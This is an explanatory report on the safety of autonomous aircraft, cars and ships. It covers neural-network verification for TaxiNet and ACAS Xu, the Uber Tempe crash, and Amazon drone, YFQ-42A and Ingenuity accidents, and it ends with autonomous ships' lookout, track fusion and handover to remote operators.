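The pooled figure applies only if the light changes at random from one time step to the next, which does not happen on a real taxiway. It overstates the risk on a bright day by a factor of ten and greatly understates it on a dark one. Even the bright-day risk is far higher than a regulator would accept, although it comes from a simplified model of an experimental system.

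The method also works for longer journeys. If the probability of failure on each stretch is at most ε, and an aircraft that survives one stretch always starts the next in a state where the same limit holds, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For example, if ε were 1%, the limit for 50 stretches would be about 39%. Developers don't need to know in what order light and dark will occur, but they need a table for every condition the aircraft meets.

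### Proofs against the worst case

Another way to avoid assuming independent errors is to allow any errors within a limit, including the most harmful sequence. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) worked backwards from the runway's edge to find every starting state from which the TaxiNet aircraft would leave the runway. The network caused failures that an aircraft with perfect vision would avoid, mainly near the left and right edges. The set of unsafe starting states was also asymmetrical, but would have been symmetrical with perfect vision.

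That analysis followed the network's actual responses to simulated images. Lin and colleagues added a proof that covers all errors up to a chosen size. They measured the network's errors on images from X-Plane, set limits wide enough to contain a given share of them, and calculated whether any sequence of errors within those limits could push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. An aircraft that started centred and straight was provably safe with limits that contained up to 99.68% of the observed errors, but not with limits that contained 99.7%.

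The 99.68% is the share of images with errors small enough for the proof to cover, not the probability of a safe journey. At five images a second, the remaining 0.32% would amount to about one larger error a minute. But the proof covers even the worst combination of smaller errors over 20 seconds, which may never occur in practice, and the earlier arithmetic shows that the effect of a single large error would often fade. The result also assumes that the simple equations describe the aircraft and that simulated images produce the same errors as images from a real camera.

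Lin and colleagues varied how strongly the hand-written controller responds to offset and heading, with errors at the 99.7% level. Some settings kept the aircraft on the runway despite the same errors under which the original settings failed. If the controller responded too strongly to the offset, it over-corrected whenever the network misjudged the aircraft's position. If it responded too strongly to the heading, the estimates could show an aligned aircraft while the real one drifted off course. This qualifies Fremont's conclusion that the network caused all the failures. Correct estimates would have prevented them, but a different controller might also have prevented some of them.

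The hardest part of all these proofs is still the camera. No equation describes every image that a real runway can produce, and recent work takes several ways around this:

- *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets error limits statistically and lets them vary with the vehicle's state, because true worst-case limits may require strong assumptions.
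- *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model with built-in randomness to stand in for what the camera would record.
- *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing benchmark that joins an image-generating network to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: offset, heading and two numbers that vary the image. Competitors check whether its output stays close to that of a simpler linear model.

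A proof about generated images covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not cover shadows if the generator never produces them.

### ACAS Xu: networks that advise a turn

Collision avoidance in these studies doesn't rely on a camera, but it involves a second aircraft that the system cannot control. The developers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, precomputed the best advice for each kind of encounter and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. This size raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. A network uses the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to score five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

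*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove statements about such a network for every input in a given range. Testing had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters but could not rule out a bad answer between two tested ones. Each unit in these networks outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger. Once it is known which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear and fairly easy to solve, but with 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The method therefore tries to solve the problem without first fixing which units output zero, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

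Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them require that the network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under certain conditions, and both held for all 42 networks tested. A property about weak left turns failed because the method found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but they later judged this acceptable. Some checks ran out of time. The implementation also used ordinary computer arithmetic, so its proofs were not fully guaranteed against rounding errors.

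These results are *open-loop*, meaning they concern one output for one input. They don't account for how either aircraft moves, so they cannot show that following the advice avoids a collision. A network can correctly advise a turn at every moment but switch the turn's direction so often that the turns cancel out. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with a model of the aircraft.

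Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks in a closed loop with the aircraft's motion. Their assumptions favored the networks: perfect sensors, an unmanned aircraft that follows all advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. If the networks could not prevent collisions under these conditions, they would not be safe under harder ones.

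The method starts from the accident and works backwards. It divides all possible near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other at the same altitude, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to the later state. It repeats this step until no earlier state is possible or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where encounters begin. Positions, speeds and angles are rounded to a grid to keep the number of states finite. Any route to a collision found this way is then replayed on the original networks without rounding.

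The search usually found a genuine failure within a minute. In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the unmanned aircraft was flying too slowly to get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more troubling case, the intruder was approaching from behind. The unmanned aircraft was already moving out of its way when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the safety system.

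In a third case, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, directly behind the aircraft, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

They proved safety under narrower conditions, though only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. One proof covers unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, around the speed of sound. Another covers a single pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the unmanned aircraft and 185 for the intruder. The first proof failed when they extended it to slightly slower unmanned aircraft, and they found another collision at 964 feet per second. They also compared their method with random simulation. In encounters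 where the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, a batch of 1.5 million simulations found 0.07 failures on average, so most batches would have found none. Such simulations are still useful for estimating how much a system reduces risk overall, but a system that prevents far more collisions than it causes can still have a flaw like the turn back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the original table, which might also have advised the slow aircraft too late, so their results do not show that compression caused every collision. Their results also do not show that any version of ACAS Xu in service is unsafe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which still studies neural compression of these tables, describes its own open-source networks as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

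Much of the field has meanwhile continued to use the 2017 networks as an open-loop benchmark. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included 186 problems based on them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a network violates one of the properties. This is more informative than a yes or no on whether a violation is possible, but it still covers only a single output and not the encounter that follows.

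### The Tempe crash: a road vehicle

A similar process occurred outside the laboratory in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Although this accident did not involve an aircraft, ship or satellite, few accidents have such a detailed public record of what an automated vehicle's software calculated. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash.

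However, it kept changing its classification of her. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It treated an object without a history or a goal as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
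|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

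The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but only the predictions in the last two rows put her in front of the car. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

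The lost seconds left the car too little distance to stop. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly braking could increase. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, ignoring any processing delay. The woman was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres away when it first recognised an emergency.

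Another design rule then suppressed braking for one second, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its limits, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard only to reduce the impact. The software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

Uber's perception software kept changing its classification of an object. The system's designers had chosen rules that discarded an object's history when its class changed and that delayed braking, and these rules turned the perception failure into a hazardous state. Uber later changed the software to keep the history and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable.

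The NTSB gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone, rather than a fault in the software. It lists Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's system switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and the factory-fitted braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

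### Why accuracy on single images is a poor guide

Judged only on whether it detected an object, the Uber software would have scored well for the last five seconds before the crash. Accuracy on single images measures how often the software is wrong, but a vehicle's motion also depends on the order and direction of the errors.

Suppose two networks each steer the aircraft from the opening example for 200 seconds. Each processes 1,000 images and misreads 50, an accuracy of 95%. The first misreads every twentieth image, and each time the aircraft drifts about 7 centimetres before the next image allows it to correct its course. The second makes all its mistakes in a row, while a shadow lies across the markings. The aircraft drifts for ten seconds and ends up 3.5 metres to the side, with a wheel off the pavement. A test that shuffles the images, as most tests do, would not reveal this difference.

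A vehicle's movement also affects which images its camera takes next. In the tests by Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet reported the correct position band for 84% of images taken on the centreline, but only 37% of those taken slightly to the left and 25% of those taken far to the left. They suggest that the network's training mostly involved aircraft following the centreline. The first mistake can therefore move the aircraft to a place where further mistakes are more likely. Average accuracy over a fixed set of images misses this effect, because a wrong answer doesn't change the next image in the set.

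Better accuracy still helps if it reduces the mistakes that lead to failure. When Păsăreanu and colleagues used only images that passed an additional check, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of failure fell. But the most accurate component can give worse control when conditions change. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019) compared an estimator tuned to be as accurate as possible under the expected sensor noise with one designed to tolerate changes in that noise. The tuned estimator gave better control under normal conditions but worse control once the noise differed substantially from what it had learned. Testing only in clear weather would therefore favour the tuned estimator, even though it would steer worse in fog.

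## What have accidents with autonomous aircraft shown?

The Tempe investigators could trace what the car's software was doing at nearly every tenth of a second. Accidents with autonomous aircraft rarely leave such a detailed public record, and in several of them nobody outside the manufacturer can tell whether a learned component was involved. Even so, it is often possible to work out how the aircraft got into a hazardous state and which step in that sequence remains a guess.

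### Pendleton: two drones that shut down in mid-air

In December 2024 Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and lands without a pilot. On the morning of 16 December one MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes about 3.7 seconds and ends at roughly 130 kilometres per hour.

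*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story that appeared in Claims Journal, describes the crashes based on NTSB documents. The drones estimated their height with lidar, which sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. False lidar readings led the software to determine that the drone had landed, so it stopped the motors, as it should after a real landing.

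RecallCheck's copy of the NTSB record (WPR25LA063), *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. According to DroneDJ (2025), the update had made the lidar more sensitive, which could explain the false altitude. Lidar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is about 440 nanoseconds for the ground 66 metres below and about 3 for a raindrop half a metre below the sensor. A raindrop's echo is faint, so a lidar set to ignore faint echoes would not register it, but a more sensitive one might report that the ground is half a metre away.

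The update and the false altitude are well established, but sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes light rain and says the NTSB found that the update made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The record lists the weather as "VMC", meaning good enough to fly by eye, which doesn't rule out light rain.

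Dust may also expose the same weakness. Amazon paused its commercial drone flights in January 2025 and later said that dust in Arizona had interfered with the altitude sensors but had never affected flight safety. It tested the fix in more than 5,000 flights, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. The FAA approved the changes in March. Amazon denied that the December crashes were the primary reason for the pause.

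The older MK27 might have survived the same false reading. It had two metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in at touchdown. One of three unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg said that its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, indicated one. At 217 feet both switches would still have been extended, so the software would have rejected the lidar's reading. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The reason is unclear, but the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet and no longer needs to land in customers' gardens.

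Amazon called this account "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that regulators had validated the design, and that the altitude system now used several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. The first objection is partly fair, because switches can jam and nobody outside the company has rerun the flight with them fitted. However, using several altitude inputs amounts to restoring the kind of cross-check that Bloomberg's sources said was missing.

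It is unknown whether a learned component was involved. Neither the NTSB's record nor Bloomberg's story identifies one, and Amazon declined to describe how its altitude-sensing systems work.

### Arizona: a crane that was not there in the morning

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. A blog page, *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025), reproduces the NTSB's narratives of both accidents, and the times in them make the sequence fairly clear.

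| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from a rooftop and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane operator raises the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone departs on a route at about 200 feet |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

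Amazon's crews normally scanned in the morning and again around midday, so a crane raised just after the morning scan could stand for about five hours before the next one. The operator put the top of this crane at 197.3 feet, which means a drone flying exactly at its planned height would have cleared it by less than a metre.

The first drone's last logged altitude was about 200 feet, but the crane operator estimated that both drones struck between 150 and 165 feet. Either the estimate is wrong, the drones were lower than their logged altitudes, or they descended after the last entry. The second drone's log shows a descent from 200 to 60 feet in about four seconds. The log ends 160 feet past the crane, which suggests that the drone hit the boom and then fell, though FLYING notes that the order of events is unclear.

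Two Amazon MK30 drones flew into a crane, although the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) describes the model as having "detect and avoid" technology and being "independently safe". Poor visibility was not the problem, since a copy of the record at NTSB Reports (2025), an independent research site, lists daylight, calm wind, no cloud ceiling and ten miles of visibility.

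Amazon resumed deliveries two days later. techyes' *Amazon prime mk30 drone delivery crash arizona pause* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that, after an internal review, Amazon was sure neither the aircraft nor their supporting systems were at fault, and that it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The claim about fault can be true only if the detection system was not required to find a crane boom in cruise flight. In that case no component failed, and the hazard came from a gap between what the drone was built to detect and what the ground crews could know. If the system was supposed to find the boom, it failed twice. The NTSB's factual report doesn't establish whether the system was required to detect the boom, and it gives no probable cause. It is again unknown whether a learned component was involved.

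The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The second drone's launch is stronger evidence of this than the collisions. It took off on the same route more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, and neither Amazon's software nor its staff stopped it.

### Waco and Michigan: cables overhead

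On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone switches to vertical flight and uses its perception system to find a clear spot. The accident damaged some of the propellers but hurt no one.

Almost exactly a year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As it climbed away, it struck a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. It came down on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines, and the utility had to cut the power to remove it. In *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, Kimmins (2026) quotes the customer, who had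 expected the collision: "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did."

The drone had already descended past the cable's height without touching it. Several explanations fit. The perception system may never have detected the cable, which is thin and hard to see against most backgrounds, or it may have detected the cable and misjudged its position. The drone may have drifted sideways while it hovered, so that its path back up was no longer clear. Or the climb may have followed a fixed procedure that relied on the air above being clear. Only the first two would clearly be failures of perception, and it isn't known from the public accounts whether the perception system uses machine learning.

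The FAA is investigating. Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), which excerpts a report by Ars Technica, says the NTSB is still gathering information, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that both agencies are investigating. Neither agency had published a cause by late November.

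The loss of one propeller should not by itself bring an MK30 down. Amazon describes tests in which engineers use software to stop a motor, its speed controller or a propeller at different points of a flight, to check that the drone can stay in the air and return to base. A cable strike is harsher than a commanded stop because it can unbalance the aircraft or damage other parts, and it happens a few metres above the ground, with little room to recover. The Waco drone landed under control after a similar strike, but the Michigan drone did not, and no public evidence explains the difference.

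Amazon also tests the contingent landing. In February 2025, again at the Pendleton test range, employees deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 hovering there. The test ended with substantial damage but no injuries. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classes it as a collision with terrain or an object.

### The YFQ-42A: a wrong weight

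The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet built by General Atomics for the US Air Force, which wants such aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed on 6 April 2026. The reported cause is that the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

An autopilot needs accurate values for both weight and centre of gravity. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft 10% heavier than its software assumes must fly about 5% faster to stay up at the same angle to the air (the square root of 1.1 is about 1.05). The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the control surfaces. If it is further back than the software assumes, the aircraft is less stable, and a correction that would normally be right can be too large. A steady error in either value affects every command that depends on it, much as TaxiNet's persistent errors held a taxiing aircraft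 off the centreline.

Accounts of the crash do not attribute it to AI. An autopilot usually calculates weight and balance from the fuel, payload and their positions using ordinary arithmetic, and an incorrect entry or formula would be enough to make the result wrong. The crash could still easily be classed as an AI failure because the aircraft is intended to fly with a good deal of autonomy.

### Ingenuity: too little to see

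NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity made 72 flights on Mars, where radio delay rules out steering from Earth. It estimated its horizontal speed by tracking features on the ground, such as pebbles, between images from a downward-facing camera. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had designed this method for flat ground with plenty of texture. Its last flight, on 18 January 2024, took place among steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

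Ingenuity was meant to make a short vertical hop on this flight. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating. According to the explanation NASA published in December 2024, the camera images contained too little texture for the navigation software, so the helicopter touched down at high horizontal speed. It hit the slope of a ripple and tipped abruptly. The sudden rotation overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped.

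Smooth sand causes this problem because it looks much the same after the camera has moved a little, so the software can't tell whether the helicopter is staying still or sliding sideways. A laser altimeter still measures height, but not sideways motion, and motion sensors lose accuracy when used alone. For example, an acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes a speed error of half a metre per second after ten seconds.

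NASA's investigators consider this the most likely of several possible scenarios. They had no flight recorder or witness and worked partly from photographs taken afterwards. The navigation software selected and matched features by rules that engineers had written, not by a learned model. The accident still resembles dataset shift in neural networks, because a method that worked in the conditions its designers had in mind gave a poor answer outside them. This suggests that hand-written perception software needs an operational design domain just as a trained network does.

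### Do the accidents share a pattern?

In the Pendleton accident, the software relied on one unconfirmed estimate and took an action that could not be undone. The software version had recently changed, and the conditions may have differed from those in earlier tests. The other accidents share only some of these features.

| Accident | One unconfirmed estimate | Irreversible action | Changed version | Conditions outside those tested | Learned component |
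|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton | Yes, altitude | Yes, motors off in the air | Yes | Disputed | Unknown |
| Arizona | Yes, but made by people | No | None reported | Yes, a newly raised crane | Unknown |
| Michigan | Unknown | None reported | Unknown | Doubtful, given Waco | Unknown |
| YFQ-42A | Possibly, weight and balance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not attributed to AI |
| Ingenuity | Yes, horizontal speed | Partly, the touchdown | None blamed | Yes, smooth sand | No |

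Unconfirmed estimates are the most common problem in these accidents, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly every decision in a control loop depends on some estimate, so an investigator who works backwards from a crash will usually find a wrong one. To show that a missing cross-check causes accidents, we would have to know how many aircraft fly safely without a cross-check. The Arizona case also fits this category only loosely, because the estimate was a crew's finding, made three hours earlier, that the route was clear.

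Irreversibility better explains why an error became a loss. For the Pendleton aircraft, leaving the motors running for a few seconds after a real landing wastes a little battery, whereas stopping them too early destroys the aircraft. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for a shutdown than for, say, a small change of course. This stricter requirement wouldn't have helped in Arizona, where the drones followed their route and any of them could have turned away until the last moment.

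Only the Pendleton accident is recorded as involving a software change. Both drones were running the same updated software, so one mistake caused two crashes, an example of common-cause failure. The Michigan accident is hard to attribute to unusual conditions, because overhead cables are normal in American suburbs and the Waco collision had shown the danger a year earlier. If the drone's software could not handle a cable, that weakness was already known.

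### When is it an AI accident?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry on Pendleton, *Amazon Drone Incident*, attributes the crashes to "an AI malfunction". The NTSB mentioned a software update and an altitude indication in its probable cause, but not AI.

The monitor classifies the drones as "autonomous AI systems" because they use sensor inputs and software to make decisions in real time, and this reasoning is marked as AI-generated. By that test, almost any autopilot is AI, even one that only holds a ship's heading. The entry also presents two disputed claims as settled, that rain set off the false readings and that the removal of the backup sensors contributed. The OECD attaches a disclaimer that the information does not represent its official views, but a reader who only counts entries won't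 see it.

Such a broad label has some merit. Companies seldom publish which parts of a vehicle are learned, so a monitor that included only proven cases would miss real AI failures. Someone who wants to know how often autonomous machines cause damage also has little need to know whether engineers wrote the faulty function or trained it.

Preventing another such accident depends on knowing its cause. If the fault at Pendleton was a badly chosen sensitivity setting, the remedy is to change the setting and test it in rain and dust. If a trained model had learned to misinterpret lidar echoes, engineers would have to examine its training data, and the corrected model could make new errors elsewhere. Calling the accident an "AI malfunction" suggests the second remedy without evidence that a trained model was at fault.

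The NTSB's term "software update" can include changes to AI, since a retrained neural network is also installed on a drone as a software update. Searching accident records for "neural network" would therefore miss some failures of learned components, while searching the OECD's monitor would return accidents unrelated to such components.

The accidents are also hard to count. The OECD has another entry, *Amazon Halts Drone Deliveries After Crashes* (2025), which is based on news articles about the pause in January and appears to concern the same Pendleton crashes. Adding up entries could therefore count them twice. The NTSB can undercount, because it classed the Waco collision as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it.

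The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots, is more cautious in that it lists the kind of evidence behind each case, which for Michigan is only press reports. A similar field for the component that failed, with "unknown" as an option, would remove much of the confusion. Based on current public evidence, "unknown" would be the right entry for all the Amazon accidents discussed here.

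### What so few accidents cannot show

None of these accidents has been shown to result from the failure of a learned component. This doesn't mean that learned components on aircraft are safe, because the least is known about the accidents in which perception software may have played a part.

The accidents also don't establish a crash rate. Amazon said in November 2026 that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. If each flight lasts ten minutes, which is a guess, that is about 1,000 flight hours a day. At that pace, one crash in a month would be a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and one in a year about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The choice of period changes the estimate by a factor of twelve, and nobody outside Amazon knows the true number of crashes or flight hours.

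The daily figure is also an unreliable basis for estimating earlier flights. At 6,000 flights a day, Amazon would have made about 1.9 million flights between January and the Michigan crash, yet it reported only "hundreds of thousands of packages" for the year. Either Amazon reached that pace recently or many flights carry no package. Test flights complicate the total further, because Amazon says trials at its closed test site are meant to push the aircraft to their limits.

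The sample is also lopsided, since most of the cases involve one company and one type of drone. The two crashes at Pendleton had a shared cause, as did the two in Arizona, so the four are closer to two events. The records contain accidents but not the flights on which a drone detected a cable and went around it. Investigators would also need logs of uneventful flights to tell whether the perception software prevents more collisions than it allows.

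## What can go wrong when AI keeps the lookout or steers a ship?

A cargo ship may need more than a minute to get clear of a boat ahead, while a delivery drone can turn away from a cable within seconds, so the ship's lookout has to detect the hazard much earlier.

On an autonomous ship, software keeps the lookout and steers in several steps. Cameras, radar and radio broadcasts from other ships supply detections. A fusion program combines them into *tracks*, each an estimate of one vessel's position, course and speed. A planner uses the tracks to choose a course that follows the collision regulations, and an autopilot turns the rudder. Detection from camera images normally relies on a trained neural network. Engineers often write the software for the other steps by hand, though some developers train the planner too.

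### Boats that the lookout misses

Many ships broadcast their name, type and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of how to detect disguised drone boats, notes that larger vessels and passenger ships must carry AIS but small craft need not. Crews also enter the name and vessel type by hand, which makes both unreliable. Radar measures distance and direction, which is enough to track a vessel but not to tell what type it is. In rough water, radar can also lose a small wooden or plastic boat among the echoes from waves. The camera may then be the only sensor that can find the boat, but it is also the sensor most affected by glare.

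A trained detector can also rely on the wrong part of the picture. A moving boat leaves a wake that is often longer and easier to detect than the hull, so a network can learn to find wakes instead of boats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hull First, Wake Second*, tested this on about 10,000 images from three public collections. They labelled each vessel by whether it had a clear wake, then scored nine detectors by average precision, which rewards a detector for finding vessels without raising false alarms (100 is perfect). They also counted false detections on water that merely looked like a wake. These are the results for five of the nine:

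| Detector | Score, all vessels | Score, little or no wake | False detections on wake-like water |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 51.9 | 40.6 | 131 |
| Faster R-CNN | 54.6 | 43.2 | 118 |
| YOLO11-m | 57.3 | 45.5 | 109 |
| Mask2Former | 58.9 | 48.6 | 90 |
| HullWake | 61.8 | 54.6 | 62 |

HullWake, the researchers' own detector, adds separate hull and wake features to Faster R-CNN, and its training penalises confident detections based on the wake alone. It still scored 7 points lower on boats with little or no wake, while the other eight detectors scored 10 to 12 points lower.

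Boats without wakes might also be smaller or farther away, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the detectors relied on wakes. But when Wang and colleagues weakened the wake evidence for the same vessels, Faster R-CNN's average confidence score fell by 0.226 and HullWake's by 0.128. Many of the images show boats from the air, where wakes look different than from a ship's bridge. Scores on single images also don't measure how far away a ship would detect a given boat.

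If the detector misses a boat with no wake, the ship holds its course. This is serious because such a boat is usually drifting, anchored or broken down, and may be unable to get out of the way.

### Split and merged tracks

The fusion program assigns each new detection to an existing track. If it assigns them wrongly, it can split one vessel into two tracks or merge two vessels into one track.

Suppose a ferry moves at 8 metres per second and its last AIS position is 10 seconds old. That position is 80 metres behind its radar position. If the program matches only positions within 50 metres of each other, it records two ferries. A planner may then turn to avoid the false one and come closer to a real vessel. A new track also has no history, so the program needs several more detections before it can estimate the vessel's course. The Uber car in Tempe lost time in a similar way whenever its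 software reclassified the pedestrian.

Merging two vessels into one can be worse. If a dinghy follows close behind a ferry, the program may assign both echoes to the ferry. A ship that has to give way often passes behind the other vessel, so in this case it would steer toward the dinghy.

A planner can choose a dangerous route even when every vessel is tracked correctly. A tug and the barge it is towing may appear as two separate vessels with 300 metres of clear water between them, and the planner could send the ship through the gap and into the towline.

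### A legal turn that confuses the other ship

Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG), two power-driven ships that meet head-on should both turn to starboard (right). If they are crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way. Sailors have to judge where one situation ends and the other begins, because the regulations set few exact distances or angles.

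Suppose an autonomous ship and a crewed ship approach on parallel, opposite courses 300 metres apart, each with the other slightly to starboard. They will pass each other if both hold course. The autonomous ship's planner treats the meeting as head-on and turns the ship to starboard, across the crewed ship's bow. The officer on the crewed ship judges that there is no risk of collision and holds course. The regulations can support either decision.

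A planner's efficiency can also make its maneuvers hard for other crews to recognize. The regulations call for course changes large enough for the other ship to notice. A planner that has learned to avoid detours might instead make ten changes of 2 degrees each. The ships would eventually be on safe courses, but for several minutes the officer on the other ship may believe that the autonomous ship isn't giving way, and may turn as well.

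Simulations can easily miss both problems. If the other ship in the simulation always holds its course and the test measures only how close the two ships get, a planner that makes ten small turns would pass. As with the aircraft that learned to bank left, the test needs a reference other than the planner's own objective, in this case simulated officers who react to what they can observe and sometimes interpret the regulations differently.

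### A timing example

An invented example shows how delays in the chain add up. A 150-metre cargo ship travels at 14 knots (7.2 metres per second) towards a drifting fishing boat. The ship takes 30 seconds to respond to the rudder, so it covers 216 metres before it starts to turn. It then follows a circle with a radius of 400 metres. Its owner wants it to be 150 metres to the side when it draws level with the boat. That takes a turn of about 51 degrees (400 × (1 − cos 51°) ≈ 150), during which the ship moves another 312 metres forward. The order to turn must therefore come when the ship is at least 528 metres from the boat.

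If the network detects the boat at 2,800 metres (about 1.5 nautical miles), more than five minutes remain to order the turn, but if glare delays detection until 1,000 metres, only 65 seconds remain.

Now suppose the software detects the boat but cannot classify it, and calls a remote operator, who takes 90 seconds to understand the scene and order the turn. By then the ship is 352 metres from the boat. It can move only about 24 metres sideways, roughly its own width, before reaching the boat. The detector found the boat and the operator responded, so neither has necessarily broken a requirement.

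### Handing over to a remote operator

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Under the code, which is annexed to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. IMO doesn't specify how much time, which is reasonable because a tug and a tanker need very different amounts, but this leaves designers to work it out for each ship and situation. For the cargo ship above, a 90-second handover leaves ample time if detection comes at 2,800 metres but takes too long if it comes at 1,000 metres.

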